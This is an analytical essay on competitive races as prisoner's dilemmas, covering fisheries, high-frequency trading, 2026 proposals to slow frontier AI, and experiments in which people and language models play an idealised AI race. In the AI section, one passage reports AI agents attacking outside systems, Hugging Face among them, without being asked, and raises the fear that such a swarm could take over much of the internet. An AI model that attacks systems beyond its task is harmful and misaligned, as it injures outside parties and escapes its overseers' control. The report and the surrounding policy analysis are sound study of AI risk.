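The equilibrium account fits this history closely. The same captains fished for the same species under the same kind of catch limit, and they stopped racing when racing was no longer their best response. Gan's model of AI labs combines a shared hazard with a contest for a prize, but in the halibut fishery these were separate problems. The catch limit controlled the hazard, the collapse of the stock, while the contest continued at great expense for years until the quotas ended it.

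One fishery could still be an exception. In *Catch Shares Slow the Race to Fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) studied 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares, which give individuals or groups a secure part of the total catch. They matched each fishery with a similar one that had not adopted catch shares, and compared how the timing of the catch changed in the two after the reform. A season can also lengthen for other reasons, such as a change in prices or in the abundance of fish, but those would often affect the matched fishery too. They found that catch shares spread fishing over more of the year, both in a pooled model and when they combined separate estimates for the 39 pairs.

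A longer season is evidence that racing slowed, but it doesn't show that everyone gained. Alaska gave the first quotas free to people who had owned or leased boats that landed halibut between 1988 and 1990. Deckhands got none, and many lost their jobs as the fleet shrank. Anyone who wanted to start fishing later had to buy quota from those who had received it. Opponents sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the programme in 1996. For vessel owners as a group, the derby was Pareto-inferior to quotas. If the group includes deckhands, the derby was still wasteful but not Pareto-inferior, because some deckhands were better off under it.

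### Escaping without quotas or a regulator

Hardin thought a commons needed either private property or state control. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases that fit neither description in *Governing the Commons* (1990). One, at Alanya on the Turkish coast, was also a race. About a hundred fishers worked there from small boats, and in the early 1970s they fought, sometimes violently, over the best places to set their nets.

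After about a decade of trial and error, the fishers settled on a rota. Every September they list the eligible fishers and the named fishing spots, which are far enough apart that one net does not block the fish from the next. They then draw lots for starting spots. Each boat moves one spot east every day from September to January, and one spot west every day from January to May. The fish migrate along the coast, so this gives every boat a fair turn at the best spots.

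The rota changes a fisher's best response as much as a quota does. He gains nothing by leaving harbour early, because the rota fixes which days the good spot is his. Cheating is also hard to hide, because the spots worth stealing are the best ones, and the fisher entitled to one that day turns up to use it. He notices any intruder, so no one has to pay an inspector, and the other fishers support him because they will want the same support on their own good days.

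National law gave local cooperatives some authority over fishing, and the fishers deposited their list with the mayor and the local police. But no official designed the rota or enforced it from day to day, and nobody owned the fish or could sell a fishing spot.

Ostrom also described failures, including another Turkish fishery, at Bodrum, where larger boats and newcomers arrived and the fishers never agreed on a common rule. The arrangements that lasted tended to have clear limits on who could take part, monitoring by the users or by people answerable to them, and penalties that started small and grew with repeated offences. Since she looked for arrangements that had survived, often for centuries, her cases cannot show how often users succeed. They do refute the claim that users never can, and they suggest that theorists are wrong to treat the rules of a game as fixed when the players are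 changing them.

### Racing for microseconds

In high-frequency trading, computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. Much of it is ordinary market-making, in which a firm offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. Firms race for a particular opportunity, which Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) analysed in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*.

A futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades in and around New York track the same index of large American companies. Over an hour or a minute their prices move together almost perfectly, but over a thousandth of a second they are nearly uncorrelated, because news of a price change in Chicago takes time to travel. When the Chicago price jumps, every offer to sell the fund at its old price is briefly a bargain. The firm that posted the offer races to cancel it while other firms race to accept it. The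 exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so the first to arrive wins even if the rest are only a millionth of a second behind.

Suppose two equally quick firms compete for such opportunities, worth 100 in total, and each can buy faster equipment for 20. If neither buys it, they get 50 each. If only one buys it, that firm takes all 100 and nets 80, while the other gets nothing. If both buy it, they still split the 100 equally but net only 30 each. The payoffs T, R, P and S are therefore 80, 50, 30 and 0, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Once both own the equipment, they face the same choice over the next generation of it.

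In 2010 Spread Networks opened a cable between Chicago and New York that cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, at a reported cost of about $300 million. Microwave links beat it within a few years. Budish and colleagues found that the typical arbitrage opportunity between one pair of securities lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, while the profit on it barely changed. Faster trading had only raised the speed needed to capture these profits, which totaled about $75 million a year.

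Ordinary market data omit attempts to trade that came too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) uses the London Stock Exchange's record of every message, including failed attempts, for 43 trading days in 2015, so both the winners and losers of races can be identified. Among the hundred largest companies, each stock had about one race a minute. Races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about a fifth of all trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of the wins and losses.

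The average race was worth only about half the smallest step by which a price can move, but together the races cost investors about half a basis point of everything traded, or 50 pence on a trade of £10,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that around $5 billion a year was at stake across the world's stock markets, and calculated that eliminating such races would reduce the cost of trading by 17 percent. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from nine weeks of data from one exchange, so it is only a rough guide to the order of magnitude.

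#### Auctions instead of a queue

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges stop trading continuously and hold auctions at short, fixed intervals, perhaps every tenth of a second. Orders that arrive during the same interval count as simultaneous and trade at a single price. A firm that hears news a tenth of a millisecond before its rivals then benefits only if the news breaks in the last tenth of a millisecond before an auction, which happens about one time in a thousand. Otherwise, its rivals' orders arrive in time for the same auction, and the firm has to beat them on price.

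Several objections to batch auctions have some weight. An exchange that switches alone has to hold its auctions while prices keep moving elsewhere, and traders may prefer an immediate, certain trade. Some of the racing could move to the end of each interval. Batch auctions also have no record of displacing continuous trading on their own. Taiwan's stock exchange ran frequent auctions for years and changed to continuous trading in 2020. Defenders of high-frequency trading add, correctly, that computers have made markets much cheaper to use than trading floors were. This supports automated market-making, which the proposal would keep.

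A less obvious obstacle is that batch auctions would remove the profits the firms are racing for. In the example, the two firms would like to agree not to buy the equipment, which would give them 50 each. Batch auctions would give them roughly nothing from these opportunities, because the investors on the other side would keep the money. So the firms prefer even the wasteful race, which gives them 30 each, to batch auctions. They would have nothing to lose from the reform if new firms had entered until the profits were gone, as happens in the model, but that seems unlikely with six firms in most of the races.

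Exchanges earn money from the race by selling fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, concluded that this income gives established exchanges little incentive to adopt a design that would make speed worthless. The equilibrium account explains why trading firms buy speed, but the rules that reward speed have survived partly because those who could change them profit from them.

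### The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI

A handful of American companies compete at the frontier of AI, with Chinese developers some months behind. Each expects customers, investors and researchers to favour whoever has the best model. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed a public statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked governments to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. The signatories came close to describing their own situation as a prisoner's dilemma. The main harm to the group is a risk of something that has not happened, so it is harder to observe than lost fishing gear.

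In September, the head of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called on the industry to slow down. Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger.

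His plan had three steps, and they differ in what one company can do without the others:

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts with the access of an employee check a company's safety practices and report incidents | Any company alone; Anthropic committed to it at once |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | The companies together, for some measures with government support |
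| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be checked | Governments |

The step Anthropic took alone does not slow the company down, so it was the easiest of the three to take without knowing what rivals would do. It could still matter, because evaluators inside a company might detect hidden capabilities, and a limit on speed does little if a company can secretly break it.

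Rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly supported the proposal, White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Altman promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Hassabis called the direction correct but thought parts of the plan needed another look. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent evaluators but insisted that companies also had to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI". China had no plans to slow down, and its foreign ministry accused the American companies of fearmongering, although its minister of state security was warning that AI could threaten the Communist Party.

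In the running example, praising restraint changes no payoff, so a competitor that intends to defect has good reason to do it too. The endorsements show that each company was willing to be seen in favour of a slowdown. They are better evidence of a company's plans when they include a promise that outsiders can check, as Altman's did.

#### An agreement that may be illegal

Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the new name of Musk's company. They argued that the essay and the public replies amounted to an agreement among competitors to give customers slower progress for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). In their view, the law forbids the "shortcut" of replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They did not object to a company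 slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation.

Competition law deliberately keeps firms in a prisoner's dilemma over prices, because customers gain when firms undercut one another. The plaintiffs in the suit apply the same reasoning to the speed of research. That reasoning holds if faster progress only means a better product. If faster progress also raises the risk of a catastrophe, customers share that risk when the companies defect, and the case for keeping the companies in the dilemma is much weaker. Gan suggests treating standards for the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but accepts that this doesn't prove an exemption would be harmless.

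Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would exempt the most powerful companies in history from the antitrust laws. President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation, and asked why the companies' leaders wanted rules that would bankrupt them if strongly enforced.

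#### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord asks each company that trains or deploys frontier models to have four layers of control: internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor that assesses them, and an independent board committee that oversees everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

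The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and Gan calculates that it would therefore not slow the race. Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. On the same day, OpenAI launched new products designed to act more independently.

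By Ostrom's standards, the accord's one promising feature is monitoring, though it doesn't require the companies to publish what the auditors find. It has no scale of penalties and leaves out the Chinese developers. Most importantly, it doesn't address the behaviour that makes this a race. A similar halibut agreement would have had every captain inspect his lifeboats before the derby. That might well have saved lives, but it wouldn't have stopped the boats from racing on opening day.

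#### Six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. By then the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he proposed that the law require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and that it block the training or release of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. He also wanted to limit the speed of development by requiring a waiting period before a company could use a new frontier model to improve the next one.

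This time Anthropic took steps that affect its speed. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, from November to January. Amodei argued that this was substantial because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research that makes later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an instalment of a technology investor's newsletter, adds that Anthropic is moving more than a hundred additional technical staff into safety and security work, and that Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

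For the law, though, Amodei recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) took the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI labs to keep pace with rivals and satisfy investors. The difference is about as close as a real race comes to showing the gap between what a competitor will do alone and what it would accept as a common rule. It isn't a clean measurement, because Amodei says the 14 days may grow, and a company can safely recommend a strict law that it doesn't expect anyone to pass.

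A competitor in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not have delayed. Part of the explanation may be that a leader can lose six weeks and stay ahead. Amodei offers another explanation, which he calls a race to the top. Anthropic's safety practices attract recruits, and rivals copy the practices to compete for the same people. In the running example, cooperating then earns a bonus. If an actor that cooperates gets the bonus whatever the other does, a bonus of more than 6 points raises R above T and makes the game a stag hunt, and a bonus of more than 16 makes cooperating dominant. But a reputation for care probably matters most when others are careless. If only a lone cooperator gets the bonus, R stays at 60, and a bonus above 16 only makes the game chicken, in which one company is careful and the other races.

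Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Investors may have rewarded the company for restraint, judged six weeks too short to matter, or reacted to something else.

### Protecting the public or the leaders

Critics see a commercial motive in the proposal to slow the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it made the proposal. Karpf mainly objects to letting the industry regulate itself, whatever its motives. Nadella, an industry insider, raised a similar worry when he said that AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities", and Hawley feared that an exemption would let the companies collude.

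The suspicion is reasonable on the theory alone. If all the companies slow by the same amount, whoever is ahead stays ahead, so the leader gives up less than a challenger that was about to overtake it. The halibut quotas similarly turned the shares that owners had won in the derby into property. Costly audits can also keep out small competitors, although Amodei's proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a limit on capabilities restricts the leader first. The danger could be real even if the motive were self-interested, just as the derby was a very bad way to catch fish even though vessel owners profited from its end.

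In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic restrains itself too little. He argues that by racing towards superintelligence to lead on safety, the company induces others to race on both capability and safety, and that its safety standards are too low to justify this. Amodei concedes some of this. He writes that a leader has more power to raise other companies' standards, that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that a company can still set an example when it isn't in the lead. If so, a company needs some reason beyond setting an example to be first.

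### Unable or unwilling

Competitors that say they would slow down if the others did may be telling the truth or making an excuse. Their response to a rule that would bind everyone, themselves included, helps distinguish the two. An actor that wants mutual restraint but cannot coordinate it gains from such a rule, since R is above P, and should support it even if that requires some sacrifice. An actor that prefers the race will oppose the rule or water it down. Refusing to slow down alone or breaking a voluntary pledge does not show which kind of actor it is, because in a prisoner's dilemma even one that sincerely prefers mutual restraint would do both.

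Most of British Columbia's licence holders passed this test when they voted for quotas. The established stock exchanges seem unwilling to end the race, at least in Budish, Lee and Shim's account. A fast trading firm could be both unable to stop buying speed while its rivals buy it and unwilling to accept auctions that would remove the profit from being faster.

The AI companies are harder to classify. Amodei has asked for a law that could block Anthropic's own training runs, and Altman has welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. Both positions count in the companies' favour, but neither company has yet had to choose between a specific binding limit and the race. Antitrust law explains less of their inaction than it may seem to. It may well forbid an agreement on speed, but it does not forbid a company from setting its own waiting period or, as even the plaintiffs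 accept, companies from making a joint request to Congress. If a company cites antitrust law as its reason for not slowing down and then lobbies against legislation that would slow everyone, it is unwilling to slow down.

Governments can supply the binding rule that the companies lack. Trump's statements suggest that he doesn't think a slowdown would leave the country better off. He may be wrong, but this belief makes him unwilling rather than unable to impose a rule, and assurances between the companies would not change his mind. Washington and Beijing have no higher authority to impose a rule on them both, and each can use the other's refusal to justify its own. The labs' inability to coordinate is therefore partly the result of a political choice made by someone else, an obstacle that neither the fishers of Alanya nor the halibut fleet of British Columbia had to overcome.

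## What people and AI models do in experiments

In an experiment, researchers can set the monetary payoffs and change one rule while keeping the rest, which they can't do in the halibut fishery or the AI industry. Equilibrium theory has a mixed record in such tests. People cooperate more than it predicts in many prisoner's dilemmas and usually spend more than it predicts in contests for a prize.

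### A hundred rounds in 1950

The two colleagues whom Flood and Dresher recruited were Armen Alchian of UCLA and John Williams of RAND. Their game was a lopsided prisoner's dilemma, with these payoffs in cents:

| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | Alchian 0.5, Williams 1 | Alchian −1, Williams 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | Alchian 1, Williams −1 | Alchian 0, Williams 0.5 |

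In equilibrium both defect in all hundred rounds, which would have earned Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents. Cooperating throughout would have earned Alchian 50 cents and Williams a dollar. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth 1993) reports that Alchian made 40 cents and Williams 65. *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, a student course page at Stanford, reports that Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times. Together these figures imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14, while Alchian defected alone in 18 and Williams in 8.

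The LessWrong post *fairness vs goodness* describes the comments Williams and Alchian wrote as they played. Williams saw the point of cooperating almost at once, and Alchian took longer. Even after that, Alchian sometimes defected, because mutual cooperation paid Williams twice as much and Alchian thought they should end up about even. Williams thought he was simply cheating and wrote, "He's crazy. I'll teach him the hard way." So some of the defections came from a dispute over how to divide the gains from cooperation. That dispute cannot arise in the same way in a symmetric game like the running example, but real competitors are seldom symmetric.

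Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against the idea that people tend to play Nash equilibria. Nash replied that they had tested "one large multimove game", not a hundred separate ones. A strategy in such a game is a complete plan, including how to react to whatever the other player does. He wrote that always defecting was still the only exact equilibrium, but that the grim trigger was very nearly an equilibrium and nobody could be expected to reason backwards through a hundred rounds. He would have predicted cooperation with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end". He was struck by how much money the two players had failed to collect, and wrote, "One would have thought them more rational." Flood (1958) printed Nash's comment in *Some Experimental Games* and stood by the original interpretation.

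Nash had the stronger argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that two clever people cooperated for a hundred rounds does not imply that defecting would be irrational in a single round. Nash also suggested a better test, in which players would rotate opponents and learn nothing about the others' choices until the end.

### Playing a stranger once

Experimenters have since run many versions of that test, usually by pairing strangers for a single round. In *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Sally (1995) combined 37 studies from 1958 to 1992 and found an average cooperation rate of 47 percent, though some of the games were repeated and in some the players could talk first. Talking raised cooperation by roughly 40 percentage points. On the standard account, it should have no effect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because defecting remains dominant whatever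 anyone has promised.

In *Risk and Temptation*, a meta-study of prisoner's dilemma experiments, Mengel (2018) examined which payoffs explain the large differences in cooperation between games. The loss from cooperating against a defector (P − S) mattered most when players met only once or changed partners every round, while the gain from exploiting a cooperator (T − R) mattered more when they kept the same partner. Neither should matter in a one-shot game, but the difference makes sense because a player who meets a stranger mainly fears being the only cooperator, as states do in Jervis's account of the security dilemma, whereas a player with a regular partner can limit that loss to one round.

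Practice can eliminate much of this cooperation. In the one-shot sessions of *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012), students played 32 games and changed partners at random after each. From the thirteenth game on, there were almost no pairs in which both players cooperated.

People who cooperate with strangers may not be choosing a dominated option, because researchers control only the money. In a 1954 experiment that Nash helped run, players in symmetric games often settled on equal shares. Roth reads the report as an early admission that a sense of fairness can override the incentives experimenters try to create. A player who would feel bad about taking 66 from someone who cooperated may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. The decline in cooperation with practice suggests that it also has other causes, such as confusion about the game or too much optimism about other people.

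### When repetition produces cooperation

Repeating a game raises cooperation, but less reliably than the folk theorem might suggest. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pooled the choices of more than 2,000 people in experiments where each round had a fixed chance of being the last. People cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue. But cooperation often stayed low even where it could be an equilibrium, and became common only where it was also fairly low-risk for someone unsure of what the other player would do.

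One of their earlier experiments, from 2011, shows the difference. With T at 50, R at 40, P at 25 and S at 12, the grim trigger is an equilibrium once the chance of another round reaches 0.40, but it is risk-dominant only from about 0.61. Players cooperated in fewer than a fifth of their choices when the chance was 0.5, and in almost three-fifths when it was 0.75. In the running example, 0.5 also lies between the two thresholds, so A and B could easily fail to cooperate there too.

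When people know which round is the last, they still cooperate more than backward induction predicts. Friedman and Oprea summarise several experiments in which people played one ten-round game after another against different opponents. Even with experience, most people cooperated in the early rounds of a game. Cooperation began to decline around the fifth round and was rare after the eighth.

One experiment varied how quickly students could respond to each other in a game that they knew would last 60 seconds. In one version, they could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time and saw each other's switches immediately. In another, the 60 seconds were divided into eight rounds. Once behaviour had settled down, both students cooperated nearly 80 percent of the time in the continuous version and about 30 percent in the eight-round version. Further sessions had between two and sixty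 rounds, and cooperation rose almost linearly as the rounds got shorter.

Friedman and Oprea explain this with an idea from the economist Roy Radner. Suppose each player in the running example plans to cooperate up to some round and defect from then on, or as soon as the other defects. If a player plans to cooperate until the second-to-last round and the rival defects sooner, the player loses at most 22 points compared with the best possible plan, however long the game is. A player who defects too soon loses 10 points for every further round in which both could have cooperated. Over sixty rounds, waiting is therefore very nearly the best plan against any rival of this kind, and people who are content with a score slightly below the best possible will cooperate for most of the game.

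This supports the point about hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Companies that learn of each other's moves only when a product appears are in a situation much closer to the eight-round game than to the continuous one.

### Spending too much to win

People in contest experiments often spend more than the equilibrium amount. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 experiments on Tullock's contest and found that, in the median case, players spent 72 percent more than that amount. A wider review, *A Survey of Experimental Research on Contests, All-Pay Auctions and Tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2015), also found overspending to be common.

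Overspending by 72 percent can turn an expected gain into an expected loss. When four actors compete for a prize of 100, each should spend 18.75 in equilibrium and expect to gain 6.25. If they all overspend by 72 percent, they spend 129 in total, and each can expect to lose about 7. An actor who expects the others to overspend this much should spend less than 2.

Researchers have proposed several reasons, including mistakes and a wish to come out ahead of the others. Some people also just like winning. In an experiment Sheremeta published in 2010, about 40 percent of participants paid to compete for a prize worth nothing.

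So part of the waste in these contests does not come from a conflict between individual and group rationality. A player who spends 32 when 2 would be better is acting against their own interest, unless winning is worth the difference to them. Real races may well involve some overspending of this kind, and the equilibrium account would then make the racers look more rational than they are.

### Groups that lose everything

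The players in these games don't face a common disaster. Milinski and colleagues (2008) added one in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*. They gave six students €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every student paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group's payments reached €120, an average of €20 per person, everyone kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, everyone risked losing all of it.

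| Chance of losing everything if the group misses the target | Expected savings if nobody pays | Average paid by a group | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €118 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €92 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €73 | 0 of 10 |

At a 90 percent risk, the students were in something like a stag hunt. Paying an equal share leaves a student with €20, compared with an expected €4 if nobody pays, and no one gains by paying less when the others pay just enough. Half the groups still missed the target, by only about €7 on average, so they paid most of the money needed and faced the risk anyway. Groups facing a 10 percent risk were right to miss the target, since a student can expect €36 if nobody pays, but they also wasted a lot of money on contributions that fell short.

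In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had groups of ten try to avoid a loss by contributing enough between them to reach a threshold. Members first exchanged proposals and non-binding pledges. When the threshold was known, most groups reached it, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. When the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, cooperation collapsed. Members of these groups still proposed ambitious targets, but they pledged less than those targets required and contributed less than they had pledged.

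Actors can have a stronger incentive to show restraint when they know where the threshold is. Suppose each of ten actors would lose 15 in a disaster, and one unit of restraint costs 1. If the group's total restraint just meets a known threshold, an actor who withholds a unit saves 1 and loses 15. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 units. Within that range, withholding a unit makes disaster 1 percentage point more likely, which raises the actor's expected loss by 0.15 and the group's by 1.5. Withholding is now better for the actor but worse for the group, so the actors are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

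With these numbers, contributing would become worthwhile again only if the range were narrower than 15 units. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this kind of reversal in *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Groups usually avoided the disaster when the range was narrow enough for theory to predict success, and usually failed when it was wider.

This suggests that fear of a catastrophe may not be enough to hold back AI developers, who don't know where the threshold of danger is.

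### People in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports results for 338 people recruited online and paired at random. Each person played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

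Unsafe choices carried a risk of a "setback" that would wipe out the player's earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to how often the player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who had always done so, it was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback.

Suppose each player had to choose one policy for the whole race. Over the expected nine rounds, the payoffs would be:

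| | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** (Unsafe against Safe) | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| **R** (both Safe) | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **P** (both Unsafe) | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| **S** (Safe against Unsafe) | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

By this measure, none of the treatments is a prisoner's dilemma. With a maximum risk of 10 percent, two Unsafe players do better than two Safe ones, so racing is best for the pair as well as for each player. At 60 and 90 percent, the game is a stag hunt. It would be a prisoner's dilemma only with a maximum risk between about 13 and 51 percent, which was not tested. At 60 percent, a player should choose Safe only if they are at least 68 percent sure that the other will, whereas at 90 percent they need to be only 3 percent sure.

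Players could change moves during the race, which made Unsafe tempting again. Against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move in a nine-round race wins the whole prize at a tenth of the maximum risk or slightly more. Even in the 90 percent treatment, that is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe. The researchers therefore added two strategies that copy the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Among these four strategies, always playing Safe is never an equilibrium. In the 10 and 60 percent treatments, the equilibrium strategies are to always play Unsafe and to start Unsafe and then copy. In the 90 percent treatment, the only equilibrium is for both players to start Safe and then copy, which keeps both Safe throughout.

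Excluding the opening round, people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time both when it was 60 percent and when it was 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that their taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would affect how they played, but the results supported neither prediction.

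The extra Unsafe play in the 10 percent treatment is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers added that treatment after seeing how people behaved in the other two. More than two-thirds of its participants were South African, compared with fewer than a quarter in the 60 percent treatment, and the difference in Unsafe play is no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusts for nationality and other characteristics.

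The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Players may have been retaliating, or they may have been afraid of falling behind. Either reaction could keep two people racing unsafely when both would have preferred a safe race.

The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with roughly a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. But this result is statistically significant only when the analysis also includes each player's opening move, and then barely. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers say they looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed. People who fall behind quite plausibly take more risks, and earlier experiments on tournaments also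 suggest this, but this experiment adds only a little support.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same race, each against itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, came closest to the human rate of 56 percent. Google's three models chose Unsafe most often, from 73 percent for Gemini-3-Flash to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite within that range.

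The models also reacted to risk in very different ways. Pham and colleagues give a full breakdown for five of them. The table compares these five with people and with an evolutionary version of the four-strategy game, in which successful strategies spread by imitation.

| Share of Unsafe choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
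| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at 10 percent and almost never at 90. Its overall rate of 33 percent implies that it seldom chose Unsafe at 60 percent either. If both players must follow the same fixed policy, these choices are better for the pair in every treatment, since two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe players at 10 percent, and two Safe players do much better at 60 and 90. However, playing Safe is not the equilibrium of the four-strategy game at 60 percent. Opus 5 may have chosen this way partly because it was playing a copy of itself, and the result doesn't show that it worked out the payoffs.

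Averages hide how much more the human players varied than the AI models. Pham and colleagues sorted each player's first five rounds into eleven typical patterns, and the human participants showed all eleven. GPT-5-nano followed one of three mostly Safe patterns 95 percent of the time, and the two Claude models nearly always followed one of two patterns. A researcher who used copies of one model to represent a population of people or companies would miss most of that variety.

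Risk attitudes described in the prompt affected the models' play far more than people's own risk attitudes affected theirs. People's measured taste for risk had almost no correlation with Unsafe play (−0.015). When the prompt described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks, the models' rate of Unsafe play differed by 50 to 98 percentage points between the most cautious and the boldest description, depending on the model. A company that deployed such agents could probably get whatever behaviour it asked for, at least in a game this simple.

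#### Three to five players

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in races with three or more players, 180 races in all. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model's rate rises steadily with the number of players, but the payoffs for each round also change with that number, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

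Without any instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last, which looks like the play of someone afraid of falling behind. When the prompt included a bold executive, the order reversed, to 63 percent for leaders and 50 percent for those in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect this happened because Unsafe moves are faster, so players who make many of them tend to be in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano played much the same whatever its position.

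#### Did the models understand the game?

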